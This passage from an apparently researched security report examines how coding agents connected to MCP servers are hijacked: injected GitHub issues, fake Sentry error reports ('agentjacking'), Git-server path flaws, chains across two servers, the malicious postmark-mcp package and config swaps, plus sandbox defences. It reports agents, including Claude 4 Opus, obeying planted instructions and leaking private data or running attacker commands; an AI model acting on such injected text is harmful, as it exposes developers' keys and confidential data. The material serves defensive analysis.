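| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether a call stays inside the configured repository | Read other repositories on the machine | 2025.12.18 |

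The `git_init` flaw shows how tools that sound safe, such as those for creating a repository or displaying a change, can be dangerous. A hijacked agent could create a repository in the folder that holds the developer's SSH keys, stage the keys and request the diff. The server would then return the private keys as an ordinary Git result.

Cyata reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day. Anthropic reopened the case in July, after Cyata sent evidence of more direct harm, and the last fix came in December. MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, while The Hacker News (2026) gives 8.8 under an older version of the scoring system.

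Some of the difference may be due to different definitions of a leak. Cyata itself writes that the flaws load files into the model's context with "no direct exfiltration". The attacker gets nothing until the agent sends the files out.

The agent may not even need a tool that sends data. Because of a later flaw in the same server, the `git_add` tool, which stages files for the next commit, accepted paths outside the repository (CVE-2026-27735, fixed in version 2026.1.14). A file from elsewhere on the disk could end up in a commit, and if the developer then pushed that commit to a public repository, anyone could read the file.

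### How many tools reach too far?

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, call this kind of flaw filesystem capability laundering. In their definition, Reach(t) is the set of file reads and writes that an attacker can cause by steering the arguments of tool t, and B(t; d) is the set that the tool's name, description and input schema justify in a particular deployment d. The tool has the flaw if Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d), meaning that an attacker can cause at least one read or write that isn't justified. The deployment matters because a general file reader may have permission to open anything in the home directory, while a Git tool started for one repository does not.

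The researchers looked for the flaw in local servers from nine registries:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Servers listed in the registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers they tried to start | 7,222 |
| Servers whose tools they sorted by purpose | 4,806 |
| Of these, servers with signs of file access but no file-handling purpose | 787 (16.4%) |
| Servers whose source code they scanned with results | 4,292 |
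| Of these, servers with at least one suspected flaw | 2,818 (65.7%) |

The 16.4% is only a rough filter, as the paper acknowledges, because a server that remembers things for the agent has good reason to save a file. The code scan is more informative about causes. Of its 10,304 suspected flaws, 36.4% were missing checks on a path, and 61.6% were checks that an attacker could probably get around. Anthropic's reference filesystem server once had a flaw of the second kind. It compared only the beginning of a path, so permission for a folder called `ledger` would also have covered the neighbouring folder `ledger-private`.

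The team then tested selected tools by running them. They planted a fake credential outside the files each tool needed and an ordinary file inside them, and required three results:

1. Without a sandbox, the attack returns the fake credential.
2. In a sandbox that allows only the files the tool needs, a normal call still works.
3. In the same sandbox, the attack fails.

They confirmed 150 cases. In 136, the evidence was the planted text itself, and in the other 14 it was something else, such as a file the tool had written. A plain file path was enough in 144 cases. The other six needed a path wrapped in a valid document, such as a Word file.

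These results show that ordinary tools have the flaw, but not how often it occurs. In each case, the team tested one tool against one policy, and it chose tools that seemed likely to return file contents. A language model drafted the policies, and nobody measured how often it drew the boundary correctly. The tests also begin at the tool call, so they assume that the attacker has already persuaded the agent to make it.

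An approval prompt would have shown the strange path, and an attentive developer might have refused. But approving a call doesn't limit which files the server opens while carrying it out. Huang and colleagues suggest that each tool should declare the files it needs, so that the client can show the list to the developer and enforce it.

### The attacker needs somewhere to read

A hijacked agent can copy the keys into the arguments of a call to a remote server, but this helps the attacker only if the data arrives somewhere they can see it. If the agent puts the ledger service's password into a Context7 query, Upstash receives the password, but the attacker doesn't unless they have also broken into Upstash's systems. Similarly, an attacker outside the company normally can't see keys posted to an issue tracker that only employees can read.

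A public issue or pull request works much better for leaking text, as does an email to any address. A tool that can fetch any web page also works, because the attacker can run the website and read the stolen text from the URL the tool requests.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, showed how this works on GitHub. In May 2025, its researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one, a Pacman game. They then filed an issue on the game, as any stranger could. In it, they complained that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author, based on the README files of all the author's repositories.

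When the account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the game that made public the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". GitHub's server gave the model all three through a single account.

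Invariant Labs says the server's code was not at fault. Running that code locally or using GitHub's hosted copy would give the same result, because both act on the same account. The account's owner could have refused the calls in Claude Desktop, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that approval only protects people who check every detail, which is burdensome when an agent makes many calls.

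The most dependable defence, which was already available, was a token limited to the Pacman repository. It would have let the agent do its job without giving it anything private to publish. Invariant Labs recommends limiting tokens this way and allowing an agent only one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce.

### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub has since added several protections, but most would not have stopped this attack. The secret scanning added in August 2025 (Section 5) blocks calls that contain passwords or keys, but not calls that contain salaries. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) made a separate set of secret-scanning tools generally available through the MCP server. A developer can ask the agent to use them, but a hijacked agent has no reason to.

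According to GitHub (2025), the server now also filters the text of issues and pull requests before the model reads it, removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and instructions hidden in the markers around code blocks. This helps against text that a human reviewer can't see, but Invariant Labs wrote its issue in plain English.

Lockdown mode, which GitHub introduced at the same time in December 2025, would have worked. It returns an error when the agent requests an issue or pull request opened in a public repository by someone without push access (the right to change the code), and it filters out their comments. The developer has to turn it on.

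When someone proposed a filter like lockdown mode in 2025, DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. GitHub's documentation lists sorting new issues among the tasks an attacker might hijack. But strangers file many of the issues in a public project, and an agent in lockdown mode can't sort those.

The filter also has to identify trusted people correctly. Aikido, a security company, found that the filter's access check was faulty in versions up to 1.0.2, so outsiders' text might have got through. Version 1.0.3 fixed the check. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a hands-on test from August, warns that the server is still changing and recommends checking the current code.

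### When the error report contains the instructions

A careful developer may distrust an issue from a stranger, but an error report from the company's own monitoring service looks more reliable. In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, reported an attack that exploits this trust, and named it "agentjacking". Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes how it works with Sentry:

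1. The attacker finds the key that a company's website uses to send error reports to Sentry. The key is public by design, because it can only submit reports and not read them.
2. The attacker submits a fake error whose text imitates Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem and includes a command.
3. The developer asks the coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
4. The agent fetches the fake error through Sentry's MCP server, takes the text for genuine advice and runs the command with the developer's privileges.

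Sentry's server is honest throughout the attack and returns exactly what Sentry has stored. The command runs on the developer's machine and can send data to the attacker over its own connection, without going through Sentry's server. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* lists environment variables, cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories among the things the command could reach. Limiting the agent's Sentry token to read access would not help, because the attack only requires the agent to read from Sentry.

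Tenet reports an 85% success rate in tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the prompt told the agent to ignore untrusted data. The attack also worked outside the laboratory, where AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet's count of 2,388 exposed organisations is weaker evidence. It covers those with a usable public key, but an organisation is at risk only if its developers also connect a coding agent to Sentry and let it run commands.

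Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. An attacker can easily reword the text, so the filter does little. Sentry's position is understandable because its service exists to collect text from programs it doesn't control. Support tickets and documentation pages present the same problem.

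### A chain across two honest servers

Suppose the company in the ledger example also publishes a small client library in a public repository. The developer's agent has two MCP servers. A local filesystem server lets it read the folder with the company's projects, and GitHub's hosted server lets it read and answer issues. A stranger files an issue on the client library, saying that a bug appears only with certain database settings and that any assistant working on it should post the current settings.

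| Step | Tool call | What the server checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the issue through GitHub's server | The token is valid | The stranger's text enters the conversation |
| 2 | The agent reads the ledger service's settings through the filesystem server | The file is in the permitted folder | The settings enter the conversation |
| 3 | The agent comments on the issue through GitHub's server | The token allows comments | The settings are public |

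A reviewer of the filesystem server would correctly find that it stays inside its folder and never opens a network connection. A reviewer of GitHub's server would correctly find that it can't read the developer's disk and posts only what a logged-in client sends. Both reviewers would approve, but the hijacked agent would still leak the company's database settings by reading them through the first server and posting them through the second.

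The model connects the two servers by holding the stranger's request, the settings and the comment in one conversation. Neither server receives the other's calls, so the filesystem server can't detect that a stranger prompted the file read, and GitHub can't detect that the comment came from a private file. GitHub's secret scan would probably still catch a recognisable password in the comment.

A sandbox around the filesystem server doesn't break this chain if it permits access to the projects folder, since the server stays within the sandbox's limits. Only a component that handles both calls, such as the agent's application or a gateway for all of its MCP traffic, could apply a rule like "after reading a private file, don't post in public".

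Two local servers can combine in the same way. Cyata found that an agent with both the Git server and Anthropic's filesystem server could run arbitrary programs, which neither server allowed on its own. Git's settings can name a program for Git to run when it processes a file. The agent could write those settings through the filesystem server, then use the Git server to trigger the program. Cyata therefore advises companies to update each server and check which ones they run together.

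### How often the parts are available

Zhao, Hou and colleagues measured how many servers could contribute to such a chain in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025). They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, sorted the tools with a language model and manual checks, and then ran the tools in a real client to confirm what they could do.

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in text that an outsider may have written | 487 | 128 |
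| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends text to an outside destination | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| At least one | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

The servers in the 27.2% aren't defective, since their users want them to fetch web pages or send email. The more important figure is the two servers that have all three capabilities. A reviewer who checks one server at a time for complete attacks would find only those two, but by the table's counts there are roughly 1.9 million ways to pick one server for each capability.

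Many of those combinations would be useless in practice. The researchers built ten chains from popular servers and tried each one ten times in Cursor, with approval prompts turned off. Nine worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file through Gmail worked eight times. One that was meant to hide a work plan in the name of a music collection never worked, probably because there was no sensible reason to combine the tools.

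The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tested the web page, file and Gmail chain with seven model settings, five applications and three wordings of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75. Both are now old, and current models may resist such plain requests at least as well.

That is only modestly reassuring, because testing three fixed wordings doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with practice. Tenet's attack succeeded on Claude Code and Codex many months later. It probably worked because running a suggested command is a normal part of fixing an error, whereas emailing a configuration file has nothing to do with summarising a web page.

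The study covered only packages that start with a single command, and about 30% of its servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, so it probably missed some capabilities. It gives no figure for hosted servers.

### What the attacker needs in each case

None of these attacks requires the developer's password or a flaw in the login. They differ mainly in what the agent has to do and how the data gets out.

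| Attack | Where the attacker writes | What else must be true | How the data gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed Git server | Any text the agent reads | The server is an old version, and the agent requests a path outside the repository | Not through the server, so the attacker needs another tool or a public push |
| GitHub demonstration | A public issue | The agent's token covers private repositories | A public pull request |
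| Agentjacking | Sentry's error intake, with a public key | The agent can run commands | Any connection that the command can open |
| Filesystem server and GitHub's server | A public issue | The permitted folder holds private files, and the token allows public comments | A public comment |

An update fixes the vulnerability in the Git server. The other three attacks work even when the software is correct and up to date, so the developer has to remove one of the conditions in the table. Usually the easiest way is to narrow a token's permissions or the permitted folder, which also limits the damage from attacks that nobody has described yet.

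Coding agents are more exposed to leaks than most other AI applications, because an agent that reads the repository and runs commands can already reach private data and often the internet before the developer connects any MCP server. An attacker may then need only one honest server that returns text written by strangers, such as an issue tracker or an error monitor.

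## Does an approved server stay the same?

Developers usually approve an MCP server once and then use it for months. In that time, a local server's code can change, as can the command that starts it. The operator of a remote server can change anything on its own machines. Developers get a new chance to refuse after only some of these changes.

| What changes | How the change arrives | Who could notice |
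|---|---|---|
| A local package | npx or a similar tool downloads a newer release | Anyone who reads the published code |
| The launch command in a project's configuration | The developer pulls a commit or switches to another branch | Reviewers of the commit, and the agent's application if it compares the old command with the new one |
| A remote server's tool names, descriptions or schemas | The client fetches the tool list again | A client that kept the earlier list |
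| A remote server's code or its handling of data | The operator installs it on its own machines | Often only the operator |

### What pinning fixes

The configuration entry in Section 3 starts `example-docs-server` through npx without a version. npx may reuse a cached copy, but on a new laptop, or after someone clears the cache, it fetches the newest release. If an entry ends in `@latest`, npx requests the newest release at every start. In both cases the developer has approved a package name, and anyone who can publish under that name can change the code that runs.

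Pinning fixes the package to one exact version, as in `example-docs-server@1.4.2`. On npm this is a fairly strong guarantee, because npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number for different code. The guarantee is weaker for container images, since a publisher can move a tag such as `1.4` to a new image. Pinning by hash covers that case too. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. Neither kind of pin shows that the code is harmless, because a malicious package can be pinned too.

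A version pin also covers only the package it names. Most packages depend on others and accept a range of versions, so a fresh install of the same release can bring in newer code. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and flagged 425 for unpinned or unverified dependencies. Of 42 such findings checked by hand, 39 were genuine. A lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency, prevents these changes, but the developer must then install the server in a project instead of letting npx fetch it.

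Even a fully pinned program can behave differently later if it relies on an outside service. Pinning Context7's local package keeps the program that sends the query the same, but the API that answers it can still change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published servers at exact versions on an isolated machine and repeated the same test calls over eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses, three of them after a reinstall at the same versions.

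A developer who pins a server to one version misses later security fixes. For example, a copy of Anthropic's Git server pinned at version 2025.9.25, which removed the dangerous `git_init` tool (Section 6), would still have the three flaws that Anthropic fixed between December 2025 and January 2026, and nothing in the configuration file would show this. The same problem affected Claude Code's GitHub Action, which let a malicious pull request start an MCP server on the build machine (Section 3). According to the advisory in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, anyone who pinned a vulnerable version should update it themselves. A workflow that refers to a moving tag such as `v1` runs whatever release Anthropic has pointed the tag at, so it gets the fix but would also get a bad release.

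### postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email service that companies use to send things like invoices and password resets, maintains an MCP server in a public GitHub repository. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark published a copy of that code on npm as `postmark-mcp`. According to the security company Koi, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the BCC field of every email the agent sent, so an outsider received a copy and the recipients saw nothing unusual.

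Koi's software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. It linked the receiving domain to another of his side projects. He didn't answer Koi's questions, but he deleted the package from npm. Postmark said the package wasn't its own and that its services were unaffected, according to Paubox, an email security company.

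Koi calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It estimates that the server copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but calls this a guess. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and treated those as 300 organisations, but downloads also include repeat installs and automated copies. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total, little more than one week at Koi's rate.

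Koi also writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to two days later. If those dates are right, all fifteen clean releases came out within two days, so few people had time to come to trust them. The case then looks more like impersonation of a known company than a trusted developer turning malicious.

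That affects which precautions would have worked:

| Precaution | Effect on version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|
| Checking whether Postmark published the package | Would have kept out every version |
| Refusing releases less than a month old | Would have kept out every version, since the package was gone before the month was over |
| Pinning an earlier version | Would have protected only developers who installed before 17 September |
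| Reading the code changes before updating | Would have shown the added line |
| Reading the approval prompt | Useless, because the server added the address after the developer approved the call |
| Comparing tool definitions | Useless, because only the code changed |
| Limiting the server to Postmark's hosts | Probably useless, because Postmark itself would have delivered the copies |
| Checking mail logs for unknown recipients | Would have revealed the theft after the first few emails |

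Of the measures that work, the waiting period takes the least effort, but it relies on someone else examining the release in the meantime. It also delays security fixes by a month unless the developer makes exceptions for them.

### When the launch command changes

A pinned package doesn't help if someone can replace the command that starts it. Kev Breen's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, August 2026) describes how this could happen. A maintainer marks their project folder as trusted and, months later, switches to a contributor's branch to review a pull request. The branch contains a `.mcp.json` file that names a server `playwright`, after a common browser-testing tool, but gives it the attacker's command. The command runs as soon as the maintainer opens Claude Code, before they type anything and even if they aren't logged in.

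Breen's case involves a new server entry that arrives on another branch. *MCP Config Swap*, by the security researcher Belt, had already shown that an entry could also change after it was approved. The Claude Code versions he tested saved only the name of an approved server. An attacker who got a commit merged could keep the name `helper` and swap the program behind it, and Claude Code would start the new program without asking. It didn't recheck the URL either, so an attacker could point a remote server's entry to another host in the same way.

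Anthropic told Breen that this was working as designed. In its trust model, a developer who trusts a folder also trusts the project's configuration and anything they later check out there, including other branches. The company compared this to Workspace Trust in the code editor VS Code, which doesn't ask again after a pull. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, reports that the firm raised the same problem in February 2026 with Anthropic for Claude Code, OpenAI for Codex CLI and Google for Gemini CLI, and that all three declined to treat it as a flaw.

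This argument has some merit, since a maintainer who runs a contributor's test suite also runs a stranger's code, and nobody blames the test runner. But that maintainer chooses to run the tests, whereas Breen's maintainer only opened a tool to help read the change. The comparison with VS Code also holds only in part, because VS Code checks MCP servers separately and, according to Mindgard, asks the user to confirm again when a server's configuration changes. Cursor had the same name-only approval, but treated it as a vulnerability (CVE-2025-54136) and released a fix within thirteen days.

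OpenAI argued against asking again, saying that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Mindgard answers that a project's MCP configuration rarely changes, so most developers would go weeks without a prompt. That seems right for configuration files. Breen, Belt and Mindgard all propose storing a hash of the approved configuration and asking again when the configuration no longer matches it. Breen concedes that some people would click through the prompt. The hash would also miss a new release fetched by an unchanged npx command, so it doesn't replace version pinning.

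Anthropic did change the GitHub Action. According to the security company Rapid7, versions 1.0.74 and later restore `.mcp.json` from the pull request's target branch, so an outsider's copy no longer takes effect. Claude Code's documentation from November 2026 describes a prompt before an interactive session uses a project's servers. This seems to conflict with Breen's test, in which no prompt appeared, but the documentation may reflect a later change. A developer who doubts an old approval can clear it with `claude mcp reset-project-choices` (Anthropic).

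### What a client can see of a remote server

A remote server has no package for the user to pin, and the client sees only the tool definitions (names, descriptions and schemas) and the results of calls. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats by Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), notes that the protocol does not require checks of a server's identity or the integrity of its content. A server that turns hostile after approval is usually called a "rug pull".

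Tool definitions can change in the middle of a session. When a server announces that its tool list has changed, Claude Code fetches the new list without the developer reconnecting. Under the July 2026 revision, clients choose whether to receive these announcements, and each list includes a hint about how long it stays fresh (Model Context Protocol). The revision also recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order. This is meant to help with caching, but it also makes it easier for a client to hash the list and compare it with the approved one.

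Such a comparison would catch a new tool, a rewritten description or an extra parameter. It would have shown the redesign of Context7's library search, and it would catch a parameter like HiddenLayer's if an operator added one later (both in Section 4). It can't show that an operator has started to keep queries for longer or pass them to another company, because neither requires a change to the definitions.

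Chen and colleagues try to go further by testing behaviour. Their software records a tool's answers to a set of test calls when the developer approves it, later secretly repeats a random selection, and compares the answers. In a trial with an agent whose tools had been swapped for altered copies, this reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. It missed altered tools that answered every test call as the originals did. More importantly for leaks, it can't detect a server that answers correctly but also sends the data elsewhere, so `postmark-mcp` would probably have passed.

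### How often servers change

Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry, as of August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address at some point, and 40.6% had done so while every identifier stayed the same. Most of that 40.6% had only rewritten a description. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. A client with the old address in its configuration file would keep contacting the old host, so the move mainly affects new installs and clients that look the address up again.

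Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much less change than Kraishan did, over a shorter period. About 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of the servers Bharti followed for long enough did not change in 89 days, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. The two studies are compatible, because Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and looked back over up to eleven months.

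Neither study covers tool definitions, the text that matters most for hijacking an agent, because the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) does compare the tools themselves. Of the tools in the earliest versions it examined, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had been removed. This makes the objection about approval fatigue stronger here than for configuration files. A client that asked for approval after every edit to a description would ask often, and nearly always about harmless changes. New parameters and new hosts are rarer and better reasons to interrupt the user.

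### How fast a fix arrives

The operator of a remote server can fix a flaw for all its users at once. Smithery replaced its exposed token a day after GitGuardian's report, and no developer had to install anything. Local copies must be updated or removed on each machine. When the publisher of `postmark-mcp` deleted it from npm, the copies already installed kept sending emails to him, and Koi could only urge users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

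A harmful change to a remote server spreads just as fast. If `postmark-mcp` had been a hosted service, the extra line would have reached every user at once, and nobody could have stayed on an earlier version. Koi could not have read the code, and the operator could have copied one customer's emails for a week and then removed the line. A quick repair also requires an operator who still maintains the server. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, and some of those still working may have no maintainer either.

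For a local server, a developer can get most of both benefits by pinning an exact version, following the project's security advisories, and reading the changes before updating the pin. Every server needs this work regularly, and a team with twenty of them may well neglect it. It is most worthwhile when the author is unknown and the server handles data such as email or passwords, and less so if the vendor already holds the data (Section 4).

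## Which network restrictions cover MCP servers?

Companies often try to prevent leaks by limiting which internet hosts their coding agents can reach. The firewall or proxy that enforces the limit only affects traffic that passes through it, so whether the limit covers an MCP server depends on which computer opens the connection to that server. That computer can be the developer's laptop, a cloud sandbox, or one of the model provider's computers.

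### Where the connection starts

OpenAI's *Agents API* lets an application run Codex sessions that OpenAI manages. The agent's commands run in an environment that either OpenAI or the customer supplies. *Sandbox security*, OpenAI's guide to securing that environment, divides MCP servers into "executor MCPs" and "remote MCPs". Connections to executor MCPs start in the environment, so the customer has to permit the hosts those servers need. Connections to remote MCPs start in OpenAI's service. The labels depend on where the connection starts, not where the server's code runs, so a company's internal HTTP server can be an executor MCP.

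According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, one field in the configuration decides the matter for a server reached over HTTP:

| Entry | Where the connection starts | Do the environment's network rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP, with the origin set to `service` or left out | OpenAI's computers | No |
| HTTP, with the origin set to `environment` | The session's environment | Yes |
| stdio | A process in the session's environment | Yes, if the environment has any |

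If a company allows its environment to connect to only three hosts and then adds the documentation server from Section 2 without setting the origin, OpenAI connects to that server directly. The question that contains `ledger-db.corp.example` therefore doesn't pass through the company's firewall.

OpenAI can host the environment and limit its network access, but stdio servers need full network access there. A customer who wants to limit a stdio server's network access has to supply their own environment.

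OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* makes a similar distinction for applications built with its software kit. If the application connects to an MCP server itself, its developer is responsible for the network limits, whereas hosted tools run on OpenAI's side.

Coding agents on a laptop usually connect to MCP servers from the laptop. But OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes an experimental Codex setting that starts a stdio server in a remote environment, so a launch command doesn't guarantee that the server runs on the laptop.

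### What the products cover

Several coding agents come with a sandbox or firewall, but most of these restrictions apply to shell commands and not to MCP servers.

Claude Code's sandbox limits the files and domains that shell commands can reach, and it is off by default. Anthropic says local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. The sandbox's domain list also doesn't apply to the agent's own tool for fetching web pages. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default.

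Codex's default network restrictions cover commands but not MCP servers, although OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the agent as running with network access turned off by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples of what the sandbox contains. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that the profiles that set file and network limits govern local commands, while MCP servers "use their own controls". Those controls include lists of permitted tools and approval settings for each tool, but the MCP configuration guide does not mention a list of permitted domains. Codex always asks before it runs a tool marked as destructive, but the server's author supplies that mark, and there is no reason to mark a search tool as destructive.

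GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on GitHub's machines behind a firewall that is on by default. GitHub presents the firewall as a way to manage the risk of leaks, but it covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall.

VS Code can sandbox an individual MCP server. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes the option, which works for local stdio servers on macOS and Linux. It is available only in VS Code's own configuration format, so a server entry in the portable `.mcp.json` file can't use it. When the sandbox is on, VS Code automatically approves the server's tool calls, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment.

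Docker Sandboxes take the opposite approach and isolate the agent, which calls MCP servers through a gateway. Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that local stdio servers run on the host (the developer's own machine), outside the sandbox, and can reach the host's files and network. Putting the agent in a Docker sandbox therefore does not isolate an unknown package that runs as a local stdio server.

Docker keeps OAuth tokens in the host's credential store, so a hijacked agent can use a server but can't copy its token. But by default, the agent can also search the servers registered on the host and attach more of them during a session. Starting the sandbox with a fixed list of servers prevents this.

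| Restriction | Local stdio servers | Connections to remote servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Not covered | Not covered |
| Codex's permission profiles | Not covered | Not covered |
| Copilot cloud agent's firewall | Not covered | Not covered |
| VS Code's server sandbox | Covered if the developer turns it on, except on Windows | Not covered |
| Docker Sandboxes | Run on the host, outside the sandbox | Go through the gateway |
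| The whole agent in a container or virtual machine | Covered | Covered if the agent itself opens the connection |

### Putting the whole agent inside

The usual remedy, shown in the last row, is to start the coding agent inside a container or virtual machine, so the local servers it launches run there too. Anthropic recommends this for anyone who wants Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers behind the same boundary as its shell commands. It publishes an example container whose firewall blocks every host that isn't on an allowlist, and OpenAI has a similar one for Codex.

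Anthropic also offers the sandbox runtime, a lighter tool that uses operating system restrictions to isolate a process without a container. It can wrap all of Claude Code or a single MCP server, and it is still a preview. It blocks all network access until the developer permits some. Claude Code needs access to the model provider's address, plus two more if the user logs in with an account. Each remote MCP server adds at least one address.

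The runtime has to limit file access as well as network access. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025), which introduced the runtime, explains that a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys without a network limit, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access without a file limit. For example, an agent that can write to the file listing its MCP servers can add one that starts outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens the agent normally. The runtime blocks writes to a project's main `.mcp.json`, but the developer has to protect the other configuration files. On Linux, the runtime sets its list of blocked paths only at launch, so it can miss a repository that the agent creates later.

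Even if everything runs inside a container, data can still leave through any connection the container permits. Anthropic warns that any approach with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that isolation doesn't change what goes to the model provider. OpenAI says that if Codex runs in OpenAI's example container without Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials. It recommends keeping keys for other companies' services outside the environment, where a proxy can add them to approved requests.

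When the agent and its MCP servers share one container, each of them can reach every service that any of them needs. If the agent needs GitHub, the documentation server needs its API and a third server needs an email service, the container has to permit all three. The documentation server can then send data to GitHub or through the email service, although it needs neither. Giving each server its own sandbox avoids this.

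### AgentBound: a container for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits each MCP server to the access the user grants it. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The idea comes from Android, where an app declares its permissions. When the agent starts the server, the user turns each general permission into a specific one, for instance read access to one folder or a connection to one host. The server then runs unmodified in a Docker container that allows only those specific permissions.

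The network limit works in three steps:

1. The container installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, with the network still open.
2. It looks up the numerical addresses of the permitted hosts and adds them to its firewall.
3. It blocks all other traffic and starts the server.

A package that runs code during installation does so before the firewall takes effect, although at that point it may have access only to what the user has granted the container. Because the firewall rules use IP addresses, a server could probably reach another website that shares an address with a permitted one, as many sites behind large content delivery networks do.

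The researchers first tested whether software can write the manifests. They took the 300 most-starred servers in the PulseMCP directory, of which they could download 296, and had language models read the code. The manifests listed outgoing connections for 83.1% of the servers, reading environment variables for 79.6%, reading files for 74.1% and writing files for 49.3%. Most of these popular servers apparently need both to read data and to make outgoing connections, so a sandbox can rarely simply block the network.

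The paper's headline figure is that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' maintainers and got 25 replies, of which 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still under discussion. The 80.9% is 17 of the 21 decided cases, so it is a rough estimate that leaves out the maintainers who didn't reply. For a more reliable check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 permissions (96.4%). Most of the disagreements were permissions that the software had left out, which might break a server but wouldn't expose anything.

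They then ran hostile servers in the container:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Server that steals an SSH key, without a sandbox | Steals the key |
| The same server with the network blocked | Reads the key but can't send it |
| The same server with file limits as well | Can't read the key |
| Maps server and weather server that switch to another host | Blocked |
| Time server whose description tells the model to redirect payments made through another server | Not blocked |
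| Chat server with a database flaw | Not blocked |
| Ten deliberately vulnerable practice servers | Six blocked, one partly, three not |

The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and, on average, well under a millisecond to each later operation. Neither delay would be noticeable in a session with a language model.

The attacks that got through stayed within the permissions or worked only on the model, a limit that Bühler and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample of hostile servers is also small, and the test favours AgentBound because the manifests for the maps, time, weather and chat servers came from the original servers, not the altered versions. If a package is malicious from its first release, software that reads its code to write a manifest may list the attacker's host as one the server needs, and the user would then have to recognise it as wrong.

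### A local server limited to one domain

Suppose the developer in the ledger example runs the documentation server locally and restricts it in VS Code:

```json
{
  "servers": {
    "docs": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-docs-server@1.4.2"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.docs.example"] }
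      }
    }
  }
}
```

The package must already be on the machine, because otherwise npx would need to download it from the npm registry. Adding the registry to the list would be a poor fix, because anyone can publish there, so a hostile server could upload stolen files as a package under its author's account.

| What the server tries to do | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Send an SSH key to a host that belongs to the package's author | Stopped |
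| Send usage statistics to an analytics company | Stopped |
| Connect to `ledger-db.corp.example` or to the cloud metadata service | Stopped |
| Send the model's question, with the database's host name, to `api.docs.example` | Continues |
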